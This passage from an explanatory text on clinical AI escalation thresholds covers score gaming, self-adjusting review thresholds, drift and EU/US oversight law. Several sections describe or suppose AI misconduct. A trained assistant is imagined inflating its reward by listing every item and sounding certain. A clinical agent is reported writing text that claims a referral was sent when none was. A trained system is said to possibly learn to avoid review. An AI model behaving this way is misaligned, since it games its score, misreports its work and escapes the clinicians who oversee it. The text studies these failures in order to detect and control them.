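| Gradual chance of review | Spreads a large jump over a range of scores | Identical cases get different treatment, and some riskier ones skip review |
| More bands, such as a short pharmacist check before full review | Makes each jump smaller | More thresholds to defend, and staff for each level |
| Inputs that are hard to alter | Makes crossing the line expensive | Tests and delays, and loss of facts that only the patient can supply |
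| Random review below the line | Adds a chance of being caught | Reviews spent mostly on safe cases |
| Review before the benefit takes effect | Removes the gain from a request that fails | Delay for people whose request is justified |

Bands work only if the jumps between them are small. The heart system doubled its number of classes and the German payment scheme had eight thresholds, but both still rewarded moving a patient up one class.

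The transplant network tightened the balloon-pump criterion. Its committee rejected moving all patients with a pump to status 3, because for some of them the pump is the best treatment. Instead, it proposed that hospitals document that inotropes had failed before they inserted a pump, and show every 14 days that the patient still could not manage without it. The committee exempted emergencies and, after public comment, patients in whom inotropes had caused a dangerous heart rhythm. OPTN (2023) extends the inotrope requirement to similar devices inserted through a blood vessel, to which hospitals might otherwise have switched. The committee left out devices that need major surgery, reasoning that few doctors would perform it to gain priority.

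Another revision ties priority to time on a device, which hospitals can hardly speed up. Because the 2018 rule had sharply lowered the priority of patients with durable pumps, the network approved moving stable patients to status 3 after six years on the device and status 2 after eight (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026, *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy*). Priority still jumps at six and eight years, but patients can reach those thresholds only by waiting.

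The 2025 preprint recommends reviewing exceptions before the upgrade takes effect. The usual objection is that patients might die while waiting for an answer. In the published figures, 1.1% died or became too ill before the board received their application. They already held the higher status during that time, so the figure may understate the danger of delay. The preprint also cites the national board that has reviewed liver exceptions in advance since 2019. Decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

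Random review would lower the renewal service's total utility relatively little. In the earlier test on 1,000 requests, the assistant kept 800. Reviewing 5% of those would add 40 reviews. Each review would subtract 0.3 points but, with a clinician who catches half of the harmful requests, would prevent harm worth 0.075 points on average. The net loss would be 9 points, or about 0.009 per request, and the clinic would gain information that it can't get from the cases it already reviews.

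### Composite scores as training targets

People who game a threshold usually do so knowingly, but a model trained to maximise a score can produce the same result without any intention, because training favours whatever raises the score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained smaller models to reproduce its judgements. They then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

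When the language model picked the best of many sampled answers, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10. The designer sees only the imitation's score, which does not show this peak.

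A weighted sum of imperfect measures has the same problem, and correlations between the measures complicate it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues optimised a dialogue model against a combination of measures. They found that the point at which each measure stopped being useful depended on its correlation with the others, so testing each one separately would set the wrong limits. They therefore trained each measure only up to that point, which makes the limit more like a ceiling than a weight. Finding that point requires some evaluation of the real goal.

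Rubric rewards have become a common form of composite score since 2025. A grader, usually another language model, marks an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that over-optimisation comes mainly from the top of the scale, where the reward doesn't separate excellent answers from very good ones. Once a model meets most criteria, the remaining gains may come from wording that the grader scores highly. They substantially reduced the problem by comparing strong answers with one another to write finer criteria. For a clinical rubric, clinicians would need to judge those fine differences.

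Suppose a clinic trains the renewal assistant to write handover messages, scoring each by the share of safety items it mentions and by whether the clinician agrees with its recommendation. Early in training, the assistant might learn to mention a missing kidney test, which improves both the score and the clinician's decision. Later, it could raise its score further by listing every item in every message and sounding certain. The score would keep rising while clinicians stopped finding the one line that mattered. To notice this, the clinic would have to track a measure outside the score, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians catch. It would then need to stop training when that share falls.

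Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in which a clinical software agent writes text that reads like a completed referral when no referral has gone out. *ClinGuard*, their framework for checking such agents' actions, accepts a change in the record as evidence and treats the text only as an explanation. It also keeps the checking rules outside the agent's training. It is sensible to do the same with escalation rules, since a trained system may also learn to avoid review. The researchers have run the framework only on past records.

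### A threshold that adjusts itself

Some designs let the threshold learn from reviewers. HetMedAgent, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, describe, combines a general language model with specialist models that read heart scans and electrocardiograms. It predicts whether a heart patient will need admission, for what reason and how seriously ill the patient will be. A composite uncertainty score decides whether a clinician should review the prediction:

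U = ⅓ × (1 − highest specialist confidence) + ⅓ × disagreement + ⅓ × incoherence

Disagreement measures how much the specialists' findings differ in meaning. Incoherence measures how much each step of the written reasoning differs from the next. Both would make poor training targets, because a single overconfident specialist can lower disagreement, and a model that repeated the same sentence at every step would have zero incoherence.

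The system escalates when U exceeds a threshold θ, which starts at 0.5. After each escalated case, it updates the threshold:

new θ = old θ + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

If the clinician accepts the prediction, m is 0 and the threshold rises by 0.001, which gives the system slightly more autonomy. If the clinician changes it, m is 1 and the threshold falls by 0.001. When clinicians change a share *q* of escalated predictions, the threshold moves by an average of 0.001 × (1 − 2q) per escalated case. This is positive when *q* is below one half, so the threshold keeps rising until clinicians change half of the cases they see or no case crosses it.

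Nobody chose that balance point on clinical grounds. The rule in effect gives one useful review the same weight as one unnecessary review, a ratio of 1:1. At the 59:1 ratio calculated for the renewal assistant, a review is worthwhile once about one case in 60 would do harm. A service that changed 20% of its escalated cases could therefore be preventing a great deal of harm, yet this update would send it fewer cases.

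The update also raises the threshold after every approval, whether the clinician agreed with the prediction or didn't check it. Suppose 60% of escalated predictions need changing. Over 100 cases, a careful clinician changes all of those and the threshold falls by 0.02. A clinician who approves by habit and changes only 40% of the predictions raises it by 0.02, and one who approves everything raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. This failure is likely because reviewers often defer to a system's suggestion. It also reinforces itself, since each careless approval removes future cases from review.

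Wang and colleagues tested HetMedAgent on 613 past cases, using the known outcomes in place of clinicians' feedback. The system escalated 114 cases with a fixed threshold and 97 with an adjusting one. To compare the two, they divided the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, for the predictions the system kept by the score for those it escalated. The ratio was 1.47 with the fixed threshold and 1.68 with the adjusting one, which they interpret as better selection of difficult cases.

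The ratio can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose a system keeps 500 cases and is right in 90% of them, and escalates 100 cases in which its own answer is right 60% of the time. Using accuracy instead of F1, the ratio of kept to escalated performance is 1.5. If a higher threshold makes the system keep 40 of the escalated cases, including 12 errors, accuracy falls to 88.5% among kept cases and 53.3% among escalated ones. The ratio rises to 1.66, but 12 more errors reach patients without review. The published figures don't show how many errors were among the cases that HetMedAgent stopped escalating.

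A designer could correct the balance by making the steps unequal. If each accepted case raises the threshold by one step and each changed case lowers it by k steps, the threshold settles where clinicians change one escalated case in 1 + k. Counting every escalated case would still be too crude, because the threshold should depend on cases near it, and the most uncertain cases will raise the overall rate of changes. The update should use only cases close to the threshold and a random sample from just below it, where HetMedAgent gets no feedback. The threshold also needs fixed upper and lower limits. Wang and colleagues propose limiting the size of updates, requiring agreement among several clinicians, and making the threshold depend on severity. They stress that even unescalated outputs are recommendations under a clinician's oversight.

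### Drift

Even if no one games or changes a rule, it can fail because of drift, a change in patients, data or practice that makes a once-accurate model less accurate. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) warn of silent failure, in which a system keeps running within its normal range while becoming less useful. Reporting systems built around single accidents are slow to detect this. Yang, Liu and Liu recommend minimum standards for detecting drift, regular reports that break down results by patient group, and a response agreed in advance.

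Outcomes alone are too slow a signal when harm is rare. If the harm rate among kept renewals doubled from 0.75% to 1.5%, a clinic would need to know the outcomes of about 1,060 kept renewals to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and some harms take months to appear. Changes in the inputs show up sooner. If a new data feed drops hospital discharge notes, the model may rate more patients as safe, and the share of requests it escalates might fall from 20% to 14%. Over 1,000 requests, a fall that large would be far outside normal variation. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the effects of a sicker population and missing data could cancel out.

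Successful reviews can also corrupt the data used to update a model. Suppose a group of requests has a 3% chance of harm, so the assistant escalates them, and clinicians prevent 90% of the harm. The records then show harm in only 0.3% of the group. A model retrained on those records would estimate a 0.3% risk, and the assistant would start renewing the same requests automatically. The designer has to record when clinicians intervene and what they change, and estimate what the risk would be without review.

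Reviewers' performance can also drift. If busier staff replace a clinic's experienced pharmacists and catch fewer harmful renewals, the correct threshold rises even if the patients and the model stay the same. The clinic can directly measure how many problems reviewers catch by occasionally planting known ones among the escalated cases, though this wastes some of the reviewers' time.

### Changing weights and thresholds

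Someone will eventually want to change the rule, perhaps because clinicians complain about unnecessary reviews or an audit finds harm in cases that weren't sent to review. Unless one named person is responsible for the rule, such requests tend to lead to small adjustments whose combined effect nobody checks. For the renewal assistant, that person should be a clinician with authority to switch off automatic renewal, and any change should also need approval from someone who doesn't gain from more automation.

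ClinGuard's design includes many of the necessary controls. Every threshold has a version number, every pathway has a named owner, and the system logs each automated decision with the threshold version and the information available at the time. Local staff can change a threshold only within a declared range. If the rate at which reviewers override the system exceeds a set ceiling, staff adjust the threshold in shadow mode, where the new version runs on real cases without affecting them. It goes live only after clinicians have judged the results. The rule also needs a floor, because an override rate near zero may mean that reviewers have stopped checking the system's decisions.

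Before launch, the owner should write down what will trigger a review. The values below are invented, and a clinic would set its own based on its normal week-to-week variation.

| Trigger | Possible causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Share escalated moves by a quarter in a month | missing data, new patients, gaming | compare inputs with source records |
| Reviewers change fewer than 2% of escalated cases | threshold too low, habitual approval | plant known problems |
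| Bunching just below the threshold | gaming, rounding | repeat at other values, then audit |
| Any serious harm after an automatic renewal | chance, wrong label, missing hard limit | suspend that drug and review the case |
| New model version or data source | none needed | full retest before release |

Suppose clinicians ask to raise the review threshold from 1.7% to 2.2%. The change affects only requests with scores between those values. If 60 of the last 1,000 requests fall in that range, two clinicians can judge all 60 without seeing the scores, and the owner can compare the harm that review would have prevented with the time saved by skipping it. Changing the weight on harm can move every threshold and reverse decisions far from the old one, so the owner should then repeat the full test protocol on new cases.

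The log entry records the old and new values, the reason, the evidence, who approved the change and what effect they expect. It should also give a date for checking that effect, and the old version should stay available to restore. If the 2.2% threshold was expected to cut reviews by 60 per 1,000 requests but cuts them by 150, something else has changed too.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

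The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to defer to it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't set an escalation threshold or require a person to approve every clinical decision. Makers must also monitor their systems after sale, and a substantial change that they didn't plan for in the original assessment can require a new assessment.

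None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists by name, including emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that counts as a medical device already falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021 and requires makers to monitor safety after sale.

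The United States has no equivalent general duty of human oversight. Oversight matters there mainly because it helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates a product. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software is not a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. An assistant that renews prescriptions with no clinician involved would not meet that condition. The agency revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

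The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, covers revisions to software regulated as a medical device. In such a plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a maker without an authorised plan may need a new submission for a significant change.

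Yang and colleagues think these plans work well for bounded changes but less well for systems built on general-purpose models, whose behaviour can change in ways the plan does not list. The plan for a renewal service could reasonably let the service's owner move a threshold between 1.2% and 2.2% after a set test. A threshold that moves after every review, as in HetMedAgent, would be much harder to describe in a plan unless it had fixed limits and a test that could stop it from moving.
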